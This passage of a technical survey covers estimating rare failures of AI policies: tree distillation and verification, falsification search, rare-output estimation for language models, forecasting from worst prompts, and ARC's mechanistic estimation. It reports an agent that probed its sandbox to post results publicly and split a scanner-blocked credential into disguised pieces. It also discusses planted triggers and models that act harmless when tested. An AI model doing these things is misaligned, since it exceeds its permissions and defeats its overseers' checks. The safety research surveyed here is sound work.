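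The bound cannot be tightened much without more information about the disagreements. A tree trained on ordinary traffic could match the altered cruise control at closing speeds up to 25 metres per second, above which the cruise control accelerates and the tree brakes. If every disagreement ends in a crash that the tree would have avoided, the two crash probabilities differ by exactly the probability of a disagreement.

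Tree training tends to leave out rare regions because it chooses questions that reduce errors on the sampled states, which seldom come from those regions. Even if the sample included one such state, it would barely affect fidelity, so a limit on the tree's size could still remove the branch that covers it. VIPER's weighting gives dangerous states more influence on the tree, but only if the runs reached them.

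In practice many disagreements are harmless, and the bound can be far too pessimistic. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, copied the policies of five simulated drones into decision trees with 97.9% fidelity. The drones search a grid for targets and exchange messages. A model checker, a program that computes whether a formal model meets a specification, calculated a 0.3% probability of a collision within 200 steps. The model approximated the trees' errors and the other drones' behaviour statistically, and Farooq and Iqbal do not claim that 0.3% is a safe upper limit.

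They state the same bound, which allows a difference of up to 200 × 0.021 = 4.2, and call it vacuous. The bound is even weaker if the 2.1% applies to each drone separately, since any of the five can disagree with its tree. They therefore ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes and measured a collision rate of 0.2%. The agreement is reassuring about the trees, but the evidence about the networks comes from those episodes, which did not require trees.

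Farooq and Iqbal explain the small difference by noting that only 7% of the disagreements occurred near another drone. That is still about 0.3 disagreements per drone in a full episode, roughly 100 times the collision probability, so most of the disagreements near other drones must also have been harmless.

Bastani and colleagues prove an identity that accounts for the consequences of each disagreement. Applied to harm, the tree's harm probability minus the network's equals a sum over the steps of the tree's run. Each step contributes the average increase in the probability of later harm from taking the tree's action instead of the network's, if the network then takes over. A choice between two equally safe actions adds nothing. But to use the identity, the tester has to know how likely harm is after each action, which is the rare probability that the tree was supposed to help with.

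### A policy summary, a model checker and a search

In *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) expect their summary of a policy to miss some failures, so they add a search for them. They tested the method on two simulated navigation tasks, Maze and Navigation2, and on insulin dosing for a simulated diabetes patient.

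A method called CAPS summarizes a policy as a graph built from recorded runs. It groups similar states into clusters and describes each one in words, such as "near the start". Arrows between clusters show how often the runs moved from one to another. A separate network, the risk critic, learns to predict future safety costs, and any cluster with a high enough prediction counts as unsafe.

The model checker Storm then calculates the probability of reaching the goal without first entering an unsafe cluster, and compares it with a required minimum, such as 95%. The result is a proof about the graph. Storm takes the clusters, arrows and risk labels as given, so it cannot detect a dangerous transition that never occurred in the recorded runs.

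Le and colleagues accept that a pass does not show that the policy is safe, but they claim that a failure proves it is unsafe. That claim is too strong because the unsafe labels are a network's predictions, and clustering can join parts of different runs into a route that no real run could follow.

The search starts from the recorded states with the highest predicted risk and runs the policy from there. At each step, it compares the outputs of five networks trained on the recorded data for the current state and action. If the outputs are similar, the situation is probably familiar, so the search alters the state to make it less familiar. It chooses changes that increase the inconsistency between the agent's estimates of future reward before and after a step, on the theory that these estimates are least accurate where the agent has little experience. The search reports a violation when the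 risk critic's prediction passes a threshold.

A reported violation is therefore a prediction of harm that the policy may not cause, and the altered state may be one that no run can reach. Both problems make the counts hard to interpret as failures. Storm found between 5 and 11 violations in each task, while the search found 94 in Maze and 86 in Navigation2. The graph kept the policy's action in 83% of clusters in Navigation2, 51% in Maze and 37% in insulin dosing. With a simpler clustering method, these figures fell to 60%, 36% and 25%, and Storm found only two violations, both in Navigation2.

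A test with a shield gives the clearest evidence about the summary. The shield switched to a more cautious policy whenever the critic predicted high risk. With it on, the model checker Storm found no violations in either navigation task, but the search still found 63 in Maze and 57 in Navigation2. Le and colleagues take this as a reason to keep searching after a policy has passed the model checker.

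They also offer a guarantee that the combined method misses an existing violation with probability at most δ. It rests on three assumptions:

- Every unsafe run either appears in the graph or starts in a cluster flagged as high-risk.
- The risk critic's error is below a fixed limit for every state and action.
- The five networks recognise unfamiliar situations, except with probability δ.

The first assumption is close to what the guarantee is supposed to establish. A policy with a planted trigger would violate it, because the harmful run can start in an ordinary state and be missing from the recorded data. The second assumption requires the critic to be accurate in regions where it has seen no examples. The guarantee doesn't depend on the length of the search, but a search limited to 100 episodes, as in these tests, may never reach the unfamiliar situation that the networks would have detected.

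### When a surrogate is worth having

An imperfect explanation can still guide a search. If a summary suggests ten dangerous situations and nine are false alarms, the tester can run all ten in a simulator and keep the real one. In the insulin task, Le and colleagues' search returned fewer violations than a rival method, but those violations lay much further from the recorded data, where ordinary tests are least informative.

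A proof that the tree is safe for T steps can narrow the search further, because the policy must then disagree with the tree at least once in every harmful run within T steps. Disagreements are usually far more common than harm, so looking for them first gives the tester more information to guide the search. This requires a simulator that can start runs from chosen states and a signal that the search is getting closer, which a trigger such as the factors of RSA-2048 does not provide.

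Another option is to deploy the tree and discard the network. The Td bound then no longer matters, because the verified tree is now the controller. König and colleagues use failed proofs to improve such trees. When their verifier finds a set of states that leads to failure, they trace it back to an earlier point in the run and start half of the new training episodes there. They then verify the retrained tree and repeat the process.

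In cart-pole, this raised the average number of steps proven safe from 64 to at least 93. No tree reached the full 200, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory. The average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. The results were better in a task with two state variables, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In 53 of 60 runs, the method produced a tree that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every permitted start. Retraining without the failed proofs achieved this in 46 runs, so much of the success came from training and checking repeatedly.

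Deploying a tree works when it performs well enough and the verifier has an exact model of a system with few variables. Harder tasks need larger trees. Bastani and colleagues needed 9,757 nodes to control a simulated running robot, and the tree still performed slightly worse than the network. A verifier might be able to handle a tree of that size, since a tree used only by an algorithm need not be readable, but a person could hardly check it.

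For a small enough network, a verifier can also prove where the network agrees with the tree. Each leaf covers a simple range of inputs and names one action, so the verifier can check whether the network ever chooses a different action within that range. This check concerns single outputs, as did the checks that Katz and colleagues ran for aircraft. The 31-node Pong tree has 16 leaves, so it would need 16 checks. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes methods that list all unsafe regions instead of stopping at one counterexample, and a verifier could list the regions of disagreement in the same way.

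The tree and the network do not have to agree everywhere for a guarantee to carry over. Suppose the tree has an invariant, a set of harmless states that the system never leaves under the tree's control. If the network chooses the same action as the tree throughout that set, the system never leaves under the network's control either, and the guarantee has no time limit. Complete agreement is unlikely even within the set, because a tree divides the inputs along straight lines parallel to the axes and a network usually does not, which leaves thin strips of disagreement along the boundaries. The verifier then has to show that the network's action in each strip also keeps the system in the set. If it succeeds, the proof applies to the network itself, and the tree is needed only to find the invariant.

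## Language models: estimating how often a rare harmful output occurs

Such proofs are not yet possible for large language models, so researchers search for rare failures or estimate how often they occur. A language model is a policy in the same sense that a cruise control is. Its observation is the text so far, which may include a user's request, the model's own earlier words and the output of tools. Its action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and these scores determine each token's probability. A program draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If another program carries out commands in that text, a few tokens can delete a file or send a message.

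### Rare prompts and rare outputs

Let D(x) be the probability of a prompt x under the test distribution, and Q(x) the probability that a sampled response to x is harmful. The failure probability per response is the sum of D(x)Q(x) over all prompts. This sum is one in a million for a model that always produces a harmful response to one prompt in a million and never to the rest, and also for a model that produces a harmful response to any prompt with probability one in a million.

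A test that draws a new prompt each time can't distinguish these models. Sampling many responses to each prompt would eventually expose the rare outputs, but would miss the rare prompt unless the tester happened to include it. An attacker who knows the rare prompt can cause harm on every attempt, whereas one relying on rare outputs needs about a million attempts.

Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, points out that the distinction makes little formal difference, because the random numbers used to draw tokens can count as part of the input. It matters in practice because a user can choose the prompt but not the random numbers, which they can only redraw by trying again.

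### Searching for rare prompts

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how often a random prompt makes a small transformer output a chosen target token, which stands in for a harmful output. The models have one, two or four layers and always output the token with the highest logit, so only the prompt determines whether the target appears.

They drew the prompts from eight distributions:

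- hexadecimal characters
- capitalised name fragments from Python code
- Python tokens ending with a colon
- Python tokens starting with "if"
- "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation
- English words
- Spanish words
- a repeated pattern of the form "A for American R for Return"

Each token was independent of the others, so most prompts were nonsense with a realistic mix of words.

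To approximate the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random prompts per distribution. They then selected 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for random sampling to find most targets even once. The reference values are imprecise for the rarest targets, because a target with probability 10⁻⁹ comes up about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, which gives a standard error of roughly half the estimate.

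Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws prompts that favour the target more often than usual and reweights the results to correct for this. The simpler one calculates how much each token at each position would raise the target's logit, and makes helpful tokens more likely to be drawn. It treats positions separately, so it can miss a target that appears only when, say, the last two tokens are the same. The other method takes a random walk through complete prompts, replacing one token at a time, and spends more time on prompts that give the target a high logit.

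The other two methods extrapolate, so they don't need to find any prompt that produces the target. One records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on each prompt, fits a normal distribution to these gaps and calculates how often the target would have the highest logit. The other, quadratic logit decomposition, takes the network's last internal activations for n prompts and splits each prompt's activations into two uncorrelated parts. Combining every first part with every second part gives n² artificial sets of activations, or 4.3 billion from 65,536 prompts. Sorting the parts lets a computer count the combinations that produce the target without checking each one. The estimate can be wrong if the parts, though uncorrelated, still depend on each other.

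Both importance-sampling methods beat quadratic logit decomposition, which beat the normal fit. The normal fit was barely better than guessing the same number for every target. Of the two importance-sampling methods, the position-by-position method did better on smaller models and the random walk did better on larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

This ranking depends partly on the scoring. For a true probability p and an estimate q, Wu and Hilton used the loss

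p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss Wu and Hilton used is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate, 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate and infinite for an estimate of zero. Because the methods often returned zero, they adjusted the estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities before computing the loss. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a tester would not know those probabilities in practice. Their loss is finite for an estimate of zero, and the tester can choose how much more heavily it penalizes underestimates than overestimates.

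They also propose a method that works on activations and splits a rare event into more common steps. For example, if an activation has a one in ten chance of passing each of nine increasingly strict thresholds, given that it passed the one before, the probability of passing all nine is 10⁻⁹. At each threshold, the method discards the activations that fall short and replaces them with varied copies of those that pass. When overestimates and underestimates matter about equally, the method beat the best earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates matter much more, quadratic logit decomposition could do better, because it tends to overestimate.

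Importance sampling fails if nobody can find a prompt that produces the target output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but that code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. Because of such cases, the Alignment Research Center, where both worked, kept developing methods that use a network's internals.

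### Sampling from a less safe model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, without any trick to get around the training. The table shows the share of requests that led to a harmful response when the model always chose the most likely token, and the share that led to at least one among 10,000 randomly sampled responses.

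| Model | Most likely tokens | 10,000 random responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged which responses were harmful, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. Even rare mistakes matter. If a model gave 10,000 responses to each request, all harmless, a judge that wrongly flagged one response in 10,000 would still flag at least one for about 63% of requests.

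To estimate Q(x) with fewer samples, the team makes a less safe version of the model. They compare the model's average internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, and use the difference to shift its activations towards harmful responses. They then sample from the altered model and correct for the change with importance weights.

A response's weight is the product of one ratio per token, the original model's probability divided by the altered model's, so small differences compound. A ratio of 1.05 at each of 200 tokens gives a weight of about 17,000. To limit this, the team can have the altered model write only the opening tokens and the original write the rest, where every ratio is then 1. The team can also mix the two models' probabilities at each token. If the original has a share α in the mixture, no single ratio can exceed 1/α. The team sets the strength of the shift, the switching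 point and the mixture using an automatic search on a tenth of the requests.

The method's estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary responses while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It can estimate a probability near 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would include no harmful response about 95% of the time. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, which the team tested in two of the models with 20 leading questions for each trait.

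The comparison provides little evidence about much smaller probabilities. If the probability of a harmful response is 10⁻⁴, even 10,000 ordinary samples have a 37% chance of containing none, and the team excluded requests for which they found no harmful responses. They report an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4, which is too small to confirm with any feasible number of ordinary samples.

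Q(x) may also be low for one prompt but much higher for another with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response from 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.19, a factor of about 200,000.

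### Under-coverage

A less safe model can do harm often and still miss a failure mode, like the proposal in the gust example. Suppose an agent deletes a database with probability 10⁻⁸ per run. In 1% of the deletions it types a delete command, and in the rest it runs a faulty clean-up script. An altered version types the command in half of its runs but uses the script in only one run in a million. A tester who runs the altered version 128 times will almost certainly see only typed commands, all with the same weight, and will estimate a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰, which is 100 times too low.

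Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this under-coverage. For N runs and a true probability μ, they show that the variance of the estimate is

(μ²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where r is the share of altered runs in which the event occurs. The term χ² measures how much the mix of routes to the event differs from the original model's mix. In the database example, r is about 0.5 and χ² is about 490,000, but a typical batch of 128 runs would suggest that χ² is zero.

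Iterative unalignment changes the model's weights instead of its activations. In each round, it draws 128 outputs from the current altered model, then adjusts the weights to increase a search signal minus a penalty.

The search signal must guide the search before the event has ever occurred. If the event is the appearance of a particular word, the signal can be that word's log-probability averaged over every position, which changes even if the word never appears. The method therefore needs no examples of the event, unlike that of Angell and colleagues. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the signal might favour delete commands. Runs with a delete command but without the extra permissions would waste some samples but do little damage. A signal that ignored one way of deleting data would be worse, because it could cause under-coverage.

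The penalty grows as the altered model's next-token probabilities diverge from the original's. The method strengthens this penalty when the observed weights become too uneven. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure can recover a route that the search signal misses.

The tests covered 319 events on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). In each event, a given token appeared, three tokens appeared in a fixed order or in any order, or a profanity classifier gave a high score. The table gives some of the GPT-2 results as the number of samples needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. The last column also includes the computation used to train the altered model.

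| Event | Probability | Ordinary samples | Samples from altered model | Overall saving in computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, within 10 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750-fold |
| One token, within 50 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949-fold |
| "the", "was", "connect", in order | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |
| "the", "was", "connect", any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11-fold |
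| "the", "was", "and", in order | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | None (about 60 times slower) |

With 128 samples after training, 95% of estimates typically fell within a factor of about 15 for single tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷. Gemma-2 needed about four times as many samples as GPT-2 for similar events. Estimating the probability of three tokens was harder when they could appear in any order than when the order was fixed, because the altered model had to cover every ordering.

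These are the best-checked results at such low probabilities, but the events are harmless. Yang and colleagues chose them because their true probability is easy to calculate. A model assigns a probability to the target token at each position, so every ordinary run provides information even if the token never appears. The probability that an agent deletes a database can't be calculated this way, and measuring a probability of 10⁻⁹ to within 10% by ordinary sampling would take about 100 billion runs. For actual harmful responses, the evidence only extends down to probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. The longest outputs in these tests were only 50 tokens, far shorter than an agent's work on a real task.

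### Forecasting from the worst prompts in a small test

Both methods estimate Q(x) for prompts that the tester already has. A released model may receive billions of others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the worst prompts in a small test to predict how bad the worst prompt in a much larger set will be.

Jones and colleagues assume that −log Q for the worst of n prompts shrinks as a power of n. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a Q of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. Then −log₁₀ Q has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and each further tenfold increase in n should reduce it by another quarter. The worst of 10,000 prompts should therefore have a Q of about 3 × 10⁻⁵, and the worst of 100,000 about 4 × 10⁻⁴. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the largest values in many kinds of data follow one of three patterns.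 In practice, they convert each Q to the score −log(−log Q) and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores.

The forecasting method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and versions of them from before safety training. To save computation, the tests mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 prompts were used to predict the result for 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

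The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

The team also generated 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer uses to give a model its role, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They forecast how often a system prompt would lead to a misaligned choice when none in the test had done so. Their forecasts were off by about one order of magnitude on average, compared with four for the simpler method. The model's answers to these questions may differ from what it would do as an agent.

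All these forecasts assume that the test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and that the ten worst test prompts show how the tail behaves. The second assumption fails if the model has a planted trigger that the test doesn't include, because the ten worst prompts then give no information about the trigger's effect. Angell and colleagues report good predictions for unseen prompts using their own estimates of Q(x), but they seem to have divided the rewordings at random, which would put versions of nearly every request in both the test and the prediction set.

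### An agent that failed outside its tests

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods and failed in ways the company's earlier tests had not shown. OpenAI gave it to a limited number of its own staff. In one task, the model had to improve the training of a small language model and post the results only to Slack, but the public benchmark's instructions were to submit results to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox meant to block outside access, then posted its results publicly. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle.

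In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a scanner blocked its access credential, the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program was running. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from these failures and added a monitor that reviews an entire run. OpenAI then restored limited access.

A changed setting explains these failures better than rarity does. OpenAI had designed its tests for models that work for shorter periods, and it found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs. If a test ends after ten minutes, a failure that takes an hour to appear has zero probability under the test distribution, however common it is in use. The policy had also changed, because this model kept trying where earlier models stopped. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks in which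 the model had misbehaved, enough misbehaviour recurred to test the new monitor, which would have been very unlikely if the failures had a probability of one in a million.

OpenAI gives no failure rates, so chance may still have affected how often the model misbehaved across all tasks. But drawing more samples from the old tests, reweighting those samples, or extrapolating from the worst of them would not have revealed behaviour that needed a longer run.

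## Estimating rare catastrophes from a network's structure

All of these methods for language models start by running the model. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes instead to calculate the probability of a catastrophe from a network's weights, much as one can work out the chance of ten sixes in a row from the shape of a die. A mechanistic estimate is an algorithm's estimate of a network's average output, deduced from the weights and structure rather than from sampled runs. It could in principle cover events far too rare to appear in any test.

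### A catastrophe detector

The plan in the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts with a catastrophe detector C, a program that returns 1 if a model's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. ARC suggests building C from several language models that investigate each output at length. The probability of catastrophe is the average of C(M(x)) over inputs x drawn from a distribution D, where M(x) is the model's output on x.

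The detector may take much longer to run than the model, so an operator can't check every output during use. ARC would instead use the detector in training, where one process adjusts D to raise the average and another adjusts the model to lower it. This resembles the adversarial training that Christiano proposed, except that the adversary supplies a distribution and doesn't have to find an input that leads to catastrophe.

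The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers a system that pretends to be harmless during testing. Suppose it mistakes a test for real use, and acts catastrophically, once in a trillion tests. No practical number of tests would reveal this. But ARC argues that a harmless system would take a catastrophic action by accident far less often still, because such actions are complicated, so even a rough estimate of the probability could distinguish the two systems.

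In ARC's main example, the detector returns 1 only if three conditions all hold, each with probability 10⁻⁶. If an analysis of the model, the detector and the inputs shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. A tester would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one catastrophe, but could estimate each condition's probability separately in about a million runs and multiply the results.

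Three million runs, one million per condition, give only a rough estimate. Each condition occurs once per million runs on average, so there is a 75% chance that at least one of the three never appears, which would make the estimated product zero. With 100 million runs per condition, each frequency would be accurate to about 10% and the product to about 17%. The total of 300 million runs is still negligible compared with 10¹⁸.

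ARC does not expect people to understand the structure of a real network in this way. Only an algorithm has to use ARC's explanations, so they may be as long and unreadable as the network itself, unlike surrogates made for people.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that deduction can always do at least as well as sampling. To state this precisely, *Competing with sampling* treats the model and the detector as one network with weights θ and output M_θ(c, x). The context c and the input x are both random, and the estimator has to find the average output over x for a given c.

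According to the matching sampling principle, every network architecture has an estimator G, and every choice of weights θ has an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every tolerance ε:

1. G takes no more time than a constant multiple of 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].
3. G is mechanistic.

The time and error limits match what sampling achieves. The average of N runs has an expected squared error equal to the variance divided by N, so averaging 1/ε² runs gives exactly the error in the second condition. If ε is 0.01, G can use about as much time as 10,000 runs take and has to be as accurate as their average.

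The context prevents π from simply containing the answer for G to copy. Nobody knows which question about the network will come up, so π has to be useful for many different ones. The estimator only has to be accurate on average over these questions, since a question that an adversary picked could require its own explanation.

Because an explanation is useful only if somebody can find it, ARC also states a version in which an algorithm tracks the network's training and builds up π along the way, in about the time training takes. ARC thinks avoiding a catastrophe would easily justify doubling the cost of training.

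The principle alone does not guarantee a useful estimate for very rare events. If a catastrophe has a small probability p in some context, the variance is about p, so the second condition allows a squared error of about ε²p. An estimator that always returned zero would have a squared error of p², which is within the limit when p is below about ε². An estimator given the time for 10,000 runs could therefore return zero for any probability below about 1 in 10,000 and still meet the condition. ARC is also relying on the hope that a mechanistic estimator able to match sampling on every network will do far better on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones.

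ARC does not ask for more in the worst case because some networks have too little structure to exploit. Suppose a program reads 100 bits but uses only the first ten, and its output for each of the 1,024 combinations is in effect a coin toss. With time for 512 runs, a mechanistic estimator can check half of the combinations and assume that half of the others give a 1. Its estimate of how often the program outputs 1 is typically off by about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the average of 512 random runs. Knowing which bits matter helps a little, but the outputs follow no pattern, so the estimator can learn each one only by running the program.

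### What "mechanistic" means

ARC has no formal definition of its third condition. Loosely, a mechanistic estimator may draw conclusions only from a network's structure and the runs it has checked. Suppose a rough argument gives 0 as a network's average output, and an estimator runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ because it has no structural reason to expect 1 on the other inputs.

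The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), a personal account by one of its researchers, turns this into a working rule, which is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule also applies to the network's parts. If two neurons are correlated in 100 samples, the estimation method must not rely on them being correlated in general. The rule is strict because a system that has learned to look harmless, and its components, may look harmless on every sample.

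A mechanistic method can still use randomness. Suppose each number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to find the average score. A sampling method and a mechanistic method could both score the same m randomly chosen numbers. The sampling method divides the sum by m. The mechanistic method assumes that the scores average zero and are independent of each other, so it treats the unchecked scores as zero and divides the sum by 2³⁰. The two methods do almost identical work and differ only in what they assume about the unchecked numbers, which helps explain why it is hard to define a mechanistic method formally.

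The independence assumption in this example is unproven, and such assumptions can be wrong. ARC holds that when one fails, there must be a reason, which a better explanation could include. It calls this the no-coincidence principle. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes a class of random networks with nearly independent outputs as a test case for a formal version of the principle.

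### Random half-spaces

ARC's simplest result is about estimating what share of all directions lies inside every one of k random half-spaces in n dimensions. A half-space here is everything on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. Estimating this share is equivalent to estimating how often a one-layer ReLU network with random weights outputs only zeros.

If the boundaries were all at right angles to each other, the share would be 2⁻ᵏ, or about one in a billion for 30 half-spaces. Random boundaries in many dimensions are only nearly at right angles. If the vectors that define two half-spaces have an angle between them with a cosine of 0.1, the half-spaces share 26.6% of directions instead of 25%, and with 30 half-spaces there are 435 pairs to correct for. ARC's algorithm does this step by step:

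1. Start with the function that equals 1 for every direction.
2. Multiply it by a function that is 1 inside the next half-space and 0 outside.
3. Replace the product with the closest polynomial of degree at most d, and go back to step 2 until no half-spaces are left.
4. Calculate the exact average of the final polynomial.

The degree d is the largest whole number for which nᵈ is at most 1/ε². For example, if the dimension n is 100 and the budget 1/ε² is equal to a million samples, d is 3. ARC reports that the algorithm is competitive with sampling in theory and in practice.

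The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the approach to other averages of products, such as the number of solutions to a random logical formula. For that count, the approach roughly matches or beats sampling, apart from logarithmic factors. It is further behind sampling for the permanent, a quantity calculated from a random table of zeros and ones.

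Matching sampling in these problems means matching its absolute error, so the result does not show that the algorithm could accurately measure a one-in-a-billion share. The problems are also very different from a trained policy, because nothing in them is learned. ARC lists as open problems both half-spaces chosen by a training procedure and random half-spaces whose vectors follow an arbitrary normal distribution.

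### Random networks with several layers

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average of each output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) over normally distributed inputs. Each layer of an MLP computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes each sum through an activation function such as ReLU. They draw the weights at random and then keep them fixed.

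Their method, cumulant propagation, follows the distribution of the network's activations from layer to layer, describing each distribution by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from normal.

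The input to each first-layer unit is a weighted sum of normal variables, so it is also normal, with an average of zero and some standard deviation σ. ReLU sets negative inputs to zero, so the unit's average output is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. The average input to each unit in the next layer is the weighted sum of these average outputs.

The outputs of the ReLU units are no longer normal, so the next layer's inputs are not exactly normal, though in a wide layer they are close because each is a sum of many small contributions. The algorithm corrects for the remaining difference by tracking cumulants up to some order K, using polynomials to approximate the effect of the activation function. It repeats this through the last layer without ever running the network on an input. Higher orders require more computation, since a layer of 256 units has 65,536 second-order cumulants and almost 17 million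 third-order ones, counting every ordering.

A simple version of this algorithm drops the higher powers of the correlations between units. This causes little error for different units, which are only weakly correlated in a wide random network. But each unit is perfectly correlated with itself, and dropping the higher powers there causes an error that does not shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate the self-correlation terms separately and, when K is odd, also track one summary number from the next order. With both corrections, the mean squared error fell roughly in proportion to 1/nᴷ for large widths n, but without them it stopped falling as n grew.

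For networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, they prove that the best version of the method needs time of order n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling, provided that ε² is at most of order 1/n². The advantage therefore grows with the width, n. The method's error grows with depth, and the team has only a conjecture about how quickly.

They tested the algorithms on ReLU networks with 256 units per layer and used about 17 billion random runs to establish the true averages. The table compares the best versions with sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations.

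| Hidden layers | Result compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse once K reaches 4 |

Counting arithmetic operations makes the method look somewhat faster than it is. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

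In an experiment on rare events, Wu and colleagues made the last activation function return 1 if its input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so that its average output was the probability of exceeding 3. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. With that many runs, sampling does worse than a guess of zero for any probability below 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's mechanistic estimate had a relative error under 30% at probabilities of about 2 in a million, 100 times below that threshold. It beat every other method in the comparison until the probability fell to about 2 in 100 million, almost 10,000 times below the threshold.

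Deduction did better here than in Wu and Hilton's language-model experiments, where importance sampling won. But the event here is easy to describe, since it is the tail of a nearly normal distribution and the algorithm already has that information. Even then, an 8% error in the standard deviation would change the estimate more than fourfold. An input with an average of zero exceeds 3 about twice in a million runs if its standard deviation is 0.65, and about nine times in a million if it is 0.70.

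ARC's result also applies only to networks with random weights, as they are before training. ARC compares it to the base case of a proof by induction. The missing inductive step would update the estimate after each change to the weights. In a trained network, a few particular high-order cumulants may become important, and the algorithm would need a way to identify which ones to track.

Wu and colleagues made a first attempt at training with mechanistic estimates by teaching a network with 8 units per layer to imitate a random one with 16. They adjusted the smaller network's weights to lower the estimated difference between the two. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the algorithm's guarantees no longer apply once the weights stop being random. They also cite earlier work that used the second-order version of the method to train small networks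 on images of handwritten digits, so the method does not fail completely on learned weights.

Depth remains an obstacle even for random networks. The Alignment Research Center has launched a public contest to improve the algorithms. According to Cipo's *Separate-Universe Response Closure for Deep ReLU Networks*, entrants must estimate averages in networks with 32 layers of 256 units. They may use about as much computation as 65,000 ordinary runs of such a network.

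### A network with one trained layer

The closest ARC has come to a trained policy is a network with a single, very wide hidden layer. The weights into the hidden layer are random, and training sets only the weights out of it. *Competing with sampling* explains that cumulant propagation can fail in this setting because training may produce weights for which the high-order cumulants are the largest.

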